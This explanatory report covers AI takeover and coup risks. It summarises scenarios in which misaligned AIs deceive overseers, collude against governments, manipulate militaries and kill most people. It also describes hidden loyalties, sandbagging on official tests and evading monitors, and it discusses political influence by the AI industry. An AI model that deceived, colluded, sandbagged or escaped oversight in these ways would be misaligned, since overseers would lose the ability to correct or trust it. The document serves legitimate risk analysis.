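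In the scenario, the United States combines all the remedies from the payoff table. The president threatens host countries with trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats. Countries that accept inspections of their large data centres can share 15% of America's AI computing power. More than a dozen states, including Russia, India and Brazil, turn this down because they would remain dependent on the United States. They start by giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks. It secretly helps hackers and criminal groups, which makes governments need its protection more, and many eventually let it aim their drones and missiles. The authoritarian governments among them learn too late that the AIs have betrayed them.

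A story isn't evidence of how real leaders would behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thought this one's upheaval and the treaty that follows were a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. Participants play governments and companies but have no country to lose, so they may be more willing to gamble than a real cabinet.

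### When AI systems bargain with each other

Leaders could also be bound by a deal they never knew about. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described this in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They presented 2027 as the most likely year for such AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

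In the darker of AI 2027's two endings, a fictional American company suspects that its best AI is working against it. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials, trades favours among them and perhaps blackmails an especially stubborn one. China's leader, frightened by evidence that AI is misaligned, offers large concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses because America is winning.

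In the scenario "AI 2027", China's best AI is also misaligned, and it recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs want different things, but they agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, so both governments give the AIs more factories and more command of their forces. In 2029 the governments make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a new one that the two design together. It is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves its designers, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

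Few officials in *AI 2027* knowingly betray their country. Most believe first that they are protecting it and later that they are ending an arms race, so punishing corrupt officials wouldn't help much. The scenario also plays down the kind of open bargaining that Shulman describes. *AI 2027* argues that a misaligned AI could escape its data centre but would more probably stay inside, where it already has powerful computers and people's trust.

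Cotra agrees that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries could cooperate against both governments without sharing a goal, if both systems were severely misaligned. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, considers this implausible because Agent-5 is so much more powerful than the Chinese system and the two would find it hard to negotiate. Unequal parties often make deals, since the stronger one may prefer a share to a damaging fight. But the weaker AI, like a human host, would need a reason to believe that its partner would honour the agreement after winning.

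In the scenario, the two AIs secure their deal by building their promise into the successor, and each checks the design. People can't bind each other in this way, and nobody knows whether AI systems could. If AI systems can, a government that relies on one AI to guard against another has much less protection than it thinks. Otherwise, governments might be able to play one AI against the other.

### Mir Jafar's bargain

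Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab, or ruler, of Bengal in 1756, when he was 23. He soon quarrelled with the English East India Company, a trading company with its own army, and captured its base at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, took the city back in January 1757. The nawab signed a treaty that restored the Company's privileges, but the two sides still distrusted each other.

Some of the nawab's own people also wanted to get rid of him, including Mir Jafar, a senior commander he had demoted, and the Jagat Seths, a banking family who feared for their wealth. Mir Jafar invited Clive to join their plot. In the agreement that Mir Jafar signed on 4 June, the Company promised to help make him nawab, and it supplied soldiers to do so. In return, he promised large sums to the Company, with separate gifts for its army, its navy and the committee that had approved the deal. The money was to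 come from a treasury that he did not yet control.

The Company had already cheated another plotter, a merchant called Omichund, who had threatened to expose the plot unless he received three million rupees. Clive had two treaties drawn up, a real one on white paper that left Omichund out and a false one on red paper that granted his demand. Admiral Watson refused to sign the false one, so someone forged his signature, and Omichund got nothing.

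The nawab suspected Mir Jafar and ordered an attack on his palace, but then settled for Mir Jafar's promise not to join the British. Mir Jafar also sent Clive word that he would keep their agreement. Clive couldn't be sure which promise he meant to keep. At a council of war, 13 of the 20 officers, including Clive, opposed attacking at once, but Clive changed his mind about an hour later.

On 23 June about 3,000 Company troops, most of them Indian, met the nawab's army of roughly 50,000 at Plassey. Mir Jafar and two other conspirators commanded most of that army and kept their men out of the fighting. After a cannon shot fatally wounded a loyal general, the nawab begged Mir Jafar to defend him. Mir Jafar agreed, then immediately wrote to Clive urging him to advance. Another conspirator persuaded the nawab to leave the field.

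The Company kept its main promise to Mir Jafar and put him on the throne within ten days, but he then depended on its army. The Company replaced him in 1760, and restored him in 1763 only because his successor had gone to war with it. He died in 1765 after reigning for less than five years in total. Six months later the Mughal emperor, Bengal's nominal overlord, gave the Company the right to collect the province's taxes.

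Mir Jafar's deal with the East India Company is good evidence that a senior official will bargain with a dangerous outsider for a throne, and that the outsider can keep its word and still take control of the country. It is weaker evidence about AI. Mir Jafar had reason to think such a deal could work, because the Company had helped its candidate become a nawab in southern India a few years earlier, and he was still in power. Bengal's nawab also faced threats from Afghan and Maratha armies and had sent many of his best troops north. The Company needed Bengal's people to farm, trade and pay taxes. Patel pointed out that colonisers usually want to preserve a population because much of a territory's value lies in its people, while an AI with robots might have no such reason.

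### Cortés and his allies

The conquest of Mexico is closer to Shulman's scenario, because whole communities chose to work with a small and unfamiliar power. Kokotajlo had compared the conquest with AI in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a research group. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. On his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans. There he took the emperor hostage. In 1520 an uprising drove the Spanish out of the city with heavy losses, and they took shelter in Tlaxcala.

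Kokotajlo estimates that when Cortés returned in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. His allies therefore did most of the fighting. They most wanted to destroy the empire that had oppressed them, and they achieved this before they had to rely on any Spanish promise. Afterwards the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala kept its own town government and some privileges, but under the Spanish crown.

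Kokotajlo concluded in an essay that a force with better strategy and diplomacy and slightly better technology can sometimes conquer a much larger society. He thinks an AI takeover could similarly become a war between groups of people, in which one side relies on AI advisers that end up as the real rulers. He isn't a historian and based the essay on encyclopedia articles, but he later read several history books and felt that the essay held up well.

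Kokotajlo's critics objected that European diseases, above all smallpox, did more than Spanish cunning to destroy the American empires. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had taken and killed the emperor, and that it also killed Cortés's allies. He also cited another case from his essay, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean without help from disease. But Afonso took trading ports, not whole empires, and Portuguese ships were very hard for local fleets to beat. Other critics argued that horses, steel and disciplined formations gave the Spanish a much bigger technical advantage than Kokotajlo had allowed.

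These criticisms weaken the case that a slightly superior AI could conquer a healthy, well-armed country. They give much less reason to think that nobody would help it, because the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés before the epidemic. Disease may have mattered more to what happened to the Tlaxcalans afterwards. Kokotajlo himself suggested it might have helped the Spanish betray their allies once Tenochtitlan had fallen. Ships also kept bringing more Spaniards. An AI would need a similar source of growing strength, such as factories it controlled, before it could safely turn on its hosts.

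A modern government would know that the AI had escaped its makers' control, and could ask other governments and its own scientists for advice. The Tlaxcalans had no comparable way to test the Spaniards' promises, and they were already at war with the Aztecs, who threatened their independence. A modern government might still accept a deal if it felt as threatened as Tlaxcala did.

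## Could an AI company or a head of government take over the state?

An AI system that escaped its makers would need a government's help. Even a perfectly obedient system could threaten a government if the wrong person gave it orders. That person would most likely already have a good deal of authority, as a president, a general or the head of the company that built the AI.

Company leaders and heads of government rarely seize power in established democracies, because they depend on too many other people. Tom Davidson, who studies AI risks at the research group Forethought, explains why in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast. He draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so they back whoever they expect to win. A tenth of an army can sometimes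 overthrow a government that most of the army would prefer to keep, because each unit sees nobody resisting and assumes that the others have changed sides. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect one another to obey the law, so a general who announced a coup would probably get no support.

Plotters also need people's cooperation after they have won. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. With sufficiently advanced AI, plotters could use machines to fight and later to replace anyone who went on strike.

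### Loyal machines

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Such robots don't exist yet.

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. A president has to earn an official's loyalty and can lose it, whereas developers can train an AI system to be loyal. A president who is tired of slow agencies might ask for software that does what he tells it, even if he isn't planning a coup. If engineers suggested that the software should refuse unethical orders, their managers could reply that this would make it less useful.

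It is also hard to specify when an AI system should disobey. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the highest court may each accuse the other of breaking the law. The law may also not settle who should command a robot army. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the armed forces, but he isn't confident that its wording would forbid robots that obey only the president. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for staying within the law. An army that removed the operators would have to design the machines to stay within the law themselves.

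An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, working normally for a ministry or an army while secretly serving someone else. In demonstrations, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. Davidson and his co-authors think it would currently be very difficult to secretly build a hidden loyalty into a major company's model, because it takes a lot of technical work. It would become easier if AI systems took over the research. A chief executive could order them to make the next model loyal to him, and each model could pass that loyalty to its successor, until one was running military equipment. An army that tested the equipment before buying it might find nothing, because the loyalty had entered the company's systems several generations earlier.

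The remaining danger is that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to expose the plot. But as of April 2025, only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a well-known test of scientific knowledge, and Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. Fewer people within each company could have access too. Security rules might keep most employees from using the most dangerous abilities, while the chief executive demanded an exemption. And a company that automated its research would no longer need to give hundreds of researchers access to its best models.

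Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems adopted. A model secretly loyal to one person could deliberately perform badly for everyone else, so that only that person could use its real abilities and nobody else would know.

### Taking power through the army

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. All but the last require an army that already relies heavily on autonomous machines.

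| Route | Who would give the orders | What has to happen first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military robots openly obey one leader | A head of state or a general | Machines replace many soldiers | Officers, courts and legislators can see the plan and object |
| Military robots have a hidden loyalty | Most likely a company head | The army buys equipment designed with the company's AI | Testers may discover the loyalty |
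| Someone hacks the army's robots | Anyone whose AI is far better at hacking than the defenders' | Many machines share the same weaknesses | Equipment varies, and much of it is offline |
| Someone secretly builds a separate force | A company head or a head of state | Robots can make weapons without human workers | Factories take time to build and are hard to hide |

The first route could begin during a dangerous dispute with a foreign rival. Officials hurry to buy robots that can replace soldiers, and the president insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which the robots should put first if the two conflict. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, and the president's supporters dismiss the warning as speculation in the middle of an emergency.

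In Davidson's scenario, the president might not need to shoot anyone. He orders drones to clear away a protest, which human soldiers might have refused to do. He then ignores some of the limits on his power, replaces officials who object and perhaps jails one or two. Each time, people see that nobody can stop him, and fewer of them try. Davidson thinks it could be enough for 10% of the machines to be loyal to the president, if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Military robots designed that way, though it sounds cautious, would help the side that moved first.

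In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, doubts that the armed forces will hand over control so quickly. He points out that they have more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of their equipment is physically guarded, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including attack helicopters and drones, and thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid. Most of today's military drones have human pilots, and people still have to launch them. The armed forces also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the system for commanding nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

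Steckler argues against a takeover by AI acting on its own aims, but a president who wanted a robot army would face the same delays. A coup needs much less equipment than a war, though. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A president could have a small automated guard in the capital decades before the army replaced its last tank crew. But that guard would still be surrounded by a human army, whose officers would have had time to notice it and question its purpose. The military path therefore looks unlikely until machines do most of the fighting, and much more plausible after that.

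### Taking power from an elected office

Elected leaders can also remove the limits on their power gradually, without using the army. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. Leaders who do this fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and change the law to give themselves more power. Their opponents fight back, sometimes successfully. In 2002, President Hugo Chávez's opponents detained him for two days, until loyal soldiers restored him to power.

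AI could help a leader win such a struggle by letting him use existing powers more fully. Governments rarely enforce all their laws, because they lack the staff. A city that could use AI to inspect every building might start with the ones that house opposition newspapers, and each inspection would be legal. A leader could also use AI to replace the staff of institutions meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission.

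In a fictional example from Forethought, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, supposedly for national security, and gains personal access to its best systems. These systems help him win landslide victories with targeted messages, watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He then uses a cyberattack, falsely blamed on a foreign power, to justify emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can effectively oppose him.

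Taking over the state would depend partly on AI becoming very good at politics, and progress there may be uneven. Davidson told AXRP that experiments on persuasion had surprised him, including one in which researchers at the University of Zurich had AI post arguments on a Reddit forum. As he remembered it, the AI was more persuasive than nearly all human commenters. He expected AI to master political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because a developer can check a proof automatically but can't easily test whether a plan to divide the opposition would work.

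Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, asked why other people wouldn't use AI to stop the leader. Davidson replied that an opponent's AI could analyse a situation and recommend a response, but it would have no legal authority to make official decisions, and nobody outside the government could install it on the government's robots. Opponents would therefore have a better chance if they acted while people still ran the agencies and could choose which AI to use.

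A country could also lose its democracy without a recognisable coup. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar describes a United States where elections continue and people vote for whichever candidate offers the best material benefits. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe, but people don't mind because they are getting richer. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that a few identifiable people are in charge.

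The evidence for this path is better than for the military one, because elected leaders have dismantled democracies without AI. But those cases don't show how much AI would add. A leader who can already control the courts may not need excellent strategic advice from AI, and strong courts might still defeat a leader who has it.

### A company with a few months' lead

Companies have much less experience of overthrowing governments. The best-known cases were in the "banana republics", poor countries where an American fruit company helped arrange a coup. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize power. A manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons, and because armies buy from several suppliers, all of them would have to conspire. An AI company might eventually supply the weapons and also replace the soldiers, and perhaps it would have no serious competitor.

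A company could get that far ahead if, as Cotra warns, faster AI research turned a lead of a few months into an enormous one. If AI research progressed ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The gap between two companies' models would widen this much even if both companies sped up equally. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal about six months of progress at the old pace, still far short of Cotra's scenario.

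Cotra thinks a government might then have to buy its defenses from the company it had most reason to fear. If Anthropic were in the lead, people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." The police and the army would use a system that nobody outside the company could match. If the company had trained that system to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best system and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

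The lead would still last only three months, because the rival would have equally powerful AI by then, unless the company found a way to extend it. In that time, the company would have to do something irreversible or slow its rival down by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions or even sabotaging its work. Faster research wouldn't speed up everything else as much. AI might design a new weapon in a week, but building a factory for it could take much longer, which would give a government time to react.

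A company head would also have to work in secret, whereas a president could openly argue that government AI should be loyal to him. Davidson points out that if a company hid a loyalty in one of its models, someone might discover it five years later by running a new test on a saved copy. A military would probably also use hundreds of specialised AI systems for different equipment rather than one general model. A company might find it very hard to secretly control them all, especially since armed forces already watch for foreign spies among their suppliers.

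A government has a good chance of noticing and stopping a company's attempt to take over if it can judge the company's abilities for itself. But the company's AI could deliberately do badly on official tests, and a government that used the same AI to investigate would be relying on the company for evidence against itself. The argument that governments would intervene is therefore strongest before a country becomes dependent on one firm, and weakest in the situation Cotra describes.

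### What happens if the government takes over the company

Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thinks governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or partly, before any of them becomes too powerful. The executive branch would then have a lot of control over the AI's goals and when the companies release new models. Linch also finds this worrying, because it brings its own risks to safety and of concentrated power.

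Nationalisation would prevent an AI company from having too much power, but it would give the company's AI to people who already control the army. A single national project could also be years ahead of anyone else, because it would absorb its domestic competitors and their computers. Nationalisation wouldn't guarantee that elected leaders controlled the AI, either. In another of Forethought's fictional examples, the US government starts a project in 2030 and appoints a scientist to run it. He replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them build hidden loyalties into all later models, including those that run military drones. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the scientist surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

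A head of government and an AI company's leader could also work together. The head of government has legal authority and could call off investigators, but may not have the best AI. The company could supply it, and would have much less to hide from the government than if it plotted alone. Governments and AI companies also have many legitimate reasons to cooperate, such as defence contracts, so the early stages of a plot might not look suspicious.

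The partners would have good reason to distrust each other, though. Once the president had loyal systems throughout the government, he could nationalise the company. The company head might have made those systems secretly loyal to himself to prevent that. No court would enforce their agreement, and unlike Montesinos and the congressmen he bribed, they might stop needing each other soon after they succeeded.

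### A 23% chance, on certain conditions

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. More than half of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. The figure is this low mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

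The 23% applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. For example, if superintelligence had a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment had a 60% chance of being solved if it did, the chance of this outcome with aligned AI would be about 10% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23).

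The event is also much more extreme than a coup in one country. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest in *AI-enabled coups* that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize power first in the country that leads in AI. An autocrat who already ruled that country could skip this step, which helps explain why an autocracy winning the AI race accounts for so much of the estimate.

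The figures rest heavily on personal judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around the results are wide. Splitting a guess into smaller guesses can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't add evidence. A reader who thought governments were half as good at restraining companies could reasonably arrive at a figure much higher than 8%.

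The order of the routes is more convincing than the numbers because it follows from observable facts. Governments have armies, courts and police that companies lack. Davidson gave similar reasons in 2025 for thinking a company would face higher technical hurdles than a president, though he saw arguments on both sides. His agreement is only modest support, since he works at Forethought, which also published the estimates.

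### Would they keep the power they seized?

If alignment is unsolved, a person who uses AI to seize power may not keep it. A president might unknowingly give an army to a misaligned AI system that had passed every test and only appeared loyal. Forethought thinks a coup that relied on such a system could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

Finnveden argues in online comments that using an AI to attempt a coup would make it much easier for the AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust it with the means to take over and couldn't easily use people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the coup. If the AI then handed over power as instructed, that would be good evidence that it was aligned.

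Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might keep its human leader for a time because he was useful. The objection is stronger the more likely a misaligned AI is to do this. Suppose the leader starts with a 30% chance that his AI is misaligned, and an aligned AI always hands him power. If only 20% of misaligned AIs would hand it over at first, the chance that his is misaligned falls to about 8% once he takes office (0.06 ÷ 0.76). If 90% would, it falls only to about 28% (0.27 ÷ 0.97), so his apparent success is almost no evidence that the AI is aligned. Finnveden accepted that the evidence might be weaker than he had suggested. He thought that if the AI was almost certain to win in the end, whether a human had ever taken over would be partly a matter of definition.

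Fear of losing control to the AI might discourage some plotters. On the AXRP podcast, Filan suggested that a company able to hide a loyalty in its AI should worry that the AI was hiding one from the company. The head of an AI company probably has a comfortable life already, so even a 5% chance of helping a misaligned AI take over should seem like a bad gamble. Davidson was less hopeful, because a company might trust its own private tests if it had trained the AI to fool only other people's. If the company already planned to sell the AI widely, making the AI loyal to the chief executive might seem to add little risk. But he accepted Filan's point that a plotter would probably have to deploy the AI faster than planned, especially in the military, and that a company seriously worried about misalignment might hesitate.

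If the AI did stay loyal, its master could be harder to remove than any dictator in history. AI could replace even the allies who had helped him, so he wouldn't have to worry about generals changing sides or workers going on strike. Foreign rivals might still threaten him. Finnveden notes that a coup would end the race between AI companies inside one country but not necessarily the race between countries. If the rivals were close behind, the new ruler would be under pressure to give each new generation of AI more power before he had properly tested it, and he could lose control of the country through a single mistake.

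## Are officials already favouring AI companies over the public?

A president who seized power with an AI company's help would be committing a crime, but most of the everyday favours that governments do for AI companies are legal, and officials can usually defend them as good policy. A minister who refuses to regulate AI may be repaying a donor or may sincerely believe that regulation would do more harm than good, and the public can't tell which from the refusal alone.

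Three questions help separate capture from honest judgement. Did the official gain privately, for example in money or office? Did the decision depart from the official's stated aims or from the public's wishes? Is there evidence that the gain caused the decision? If the answer to all three is yes, the official has probably been captured. Without evidence that the gain caused the decision, an official who gained and broke a promise still deserves an investigation, but may have changed course for good reasons.

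Cause is the hardest thing to establish, because companies tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them. Suppose an industry funds 100 legislators, 75 of whom already support its bill. If 80 of the 100 later vote for it, the money probably changed only about five minds. Yet if 50 of 100 unfunded legislators also vote for the bill, comparing the two groups would suggest that the money won 30 votes. The money may still have helped some of the 75 existing supporters win their seats.

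### What the public wants

Americans are much warier of AI than their federal government is. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. Our World in Data, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In one, from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

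A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. On 3 November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

President Trump supports rapid expansion of data centres and has promised not to "stifle" AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia kept campaigning on AI safety and won a seat in the state senate.

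Federal policy therefore departs from public opinion, but it is consistent with what Trump told voters. His party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety, and he did so on his first day back in office. The polls also give only a rough idea of which policies people want, since someone can think AI is developing too fast and still not want the United States to slow down while China carries on. Elsewhere, governments that promote AI may be following their voters. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

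### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Three of these companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models accessed computer systems they were not supposed to.

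The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure the model does not hack other systems. A separate internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess both. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

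Nobody outside the companies enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that ignores them. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for breaking the accord but did not say what they would be.

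Suppose an auditor discovers, a week before launch, that a new model can evade monitoring. The auditor tells the board committee, whose members have a duty to a company that badly wants the launch to succeed. If they let the launch go ahead, they break a promise, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop them.

Supporters see the accord as a practical way to get safeguards quickly. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

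The accord leaves room for Congress to turn its controls into law, and the White House has taken further steps. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that within a week he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary as members. The task force could give the government more say over the companies if it can demand information from them.

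Trump has benefited from the AI industry's money. A tracker run by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, showed $42 million in AI-industry contributions to him by July 2026. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, argues that the industry's early gifts to his administration brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. Political contributions can increase a president's power over his party, even though they are not personal income.

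The evidence that this money caused the accord is much weaker. Trump had opposed AI regulation throughout, and the accord removed no existing rule. The companies also disagreed about what they wanted. OpenAI had called for a federal framework and independent oversight, and Amodei gave the Senate's majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks the day before he signed, according to Görgen. If Trump had simply been selling policy to these companies, he might well have given them the federal rules some had requested.

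### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies had another chance to buy influence in November's elections to Congress. They and their investors spent mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan, using White's tracker, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The Campaign Legal Center's total is more than $180 million, but it counts what donors gave, including to groups that conceal where their money comes from.

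The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported at the group's launch that it would share Sacks's pro-industry stance. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026).

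The table lists some of the main contests, using figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
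| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

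White gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent there had called her "Data Center Darline".

Bores was a target because he had sponsored New York's law on AI safety. But his supporters in the industry outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, and the winner held similar views on AI, so the race is not a clear case of an industry punishing a legislator for regulating it. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries.

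The AI groups became more cautious after that. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats, where a small contribution can earn a future legislator's goodwill but hardly affects who wins. Backing safe candidates also produces a high success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the main cryptocurrency network, the model for the AI groups, backed winners in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

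A super PAC can also influence legislators by frightening them. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million, enough for about two more campaigns like the one against Bores. If a hundred legislators each fear being one of the next two targets, the group can influence all of them for the price of two campaigns. As with Dal Bó's bribed committee, a promise or threat made to everyone may cost very little to keep. But legislators have to believe it, and White thinks the crypto groups lost much of their power to scare Congress when the candidates they had spent the most to support lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

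Voters often had no way to tell why these groups supported a candidate. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One branch of Leading the Future praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Texan's television advertisement did not mention AI, only investing in technology to "defeat China". Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

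These groups have openly tried to influence Congress, but nobody can yet say whether they succeeded, because the candidates they helped will not take their seats until January. Researchers could then usefully compare legislators who received the industry's help with those who held similar views on AI before the campaign but received none.

### Chips for the Emirates

The strongest evidence of private gain concerns the United Arab Emirates. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The parties signed four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and $187 million went to Trump family companies.

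In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, an Emirati investment firm that Tahnoon chairs, would use World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The issuer of a digital dollar can earn interest on the real dollars behind it. At a rate of 4%, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year for as long as the money stayed with the issuer.

Two weeks later Trump visited Abu Dhabi and agreed on a framework that would let the Emirates buy advanced American AI chips, reportedly up to 500,000 a year. The Biden administration had restricted such sales, partly out of fear that the technology would reach China. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company that Tahnoon also chairs, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

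The White House denies any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Trump said he did not know about Tahnoon's investment and that his sons were handling the business. The *New York Times* investigated the chip and crypto deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

Trump's family clearly gained, and a trust run by his children does little to separate him from their profits. It is less clear whether the chip sales departed from his stated aims. He had promised to keep America ahead of China in AI, and some officials worried that chips in the Gulf would help China. Others argued that the Emirates would buy Chinese technology if America refused to sell.

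The main evidence that the investment led to the chip approval is the timing. But on the day the Commerce Department approved G42's chips, it approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi company. That suggests a regional policy rather than a special favour to Tahnoon, although the Trump family does business in Saudi Arabia too. Investigators could learn more by checking whether officials' advice changed after the investment, or whether similar countries that had not invested with the family waited longer for approval. Without such evidence, the dealings justify serious suspicion but do not prove that the investment bought the approval.

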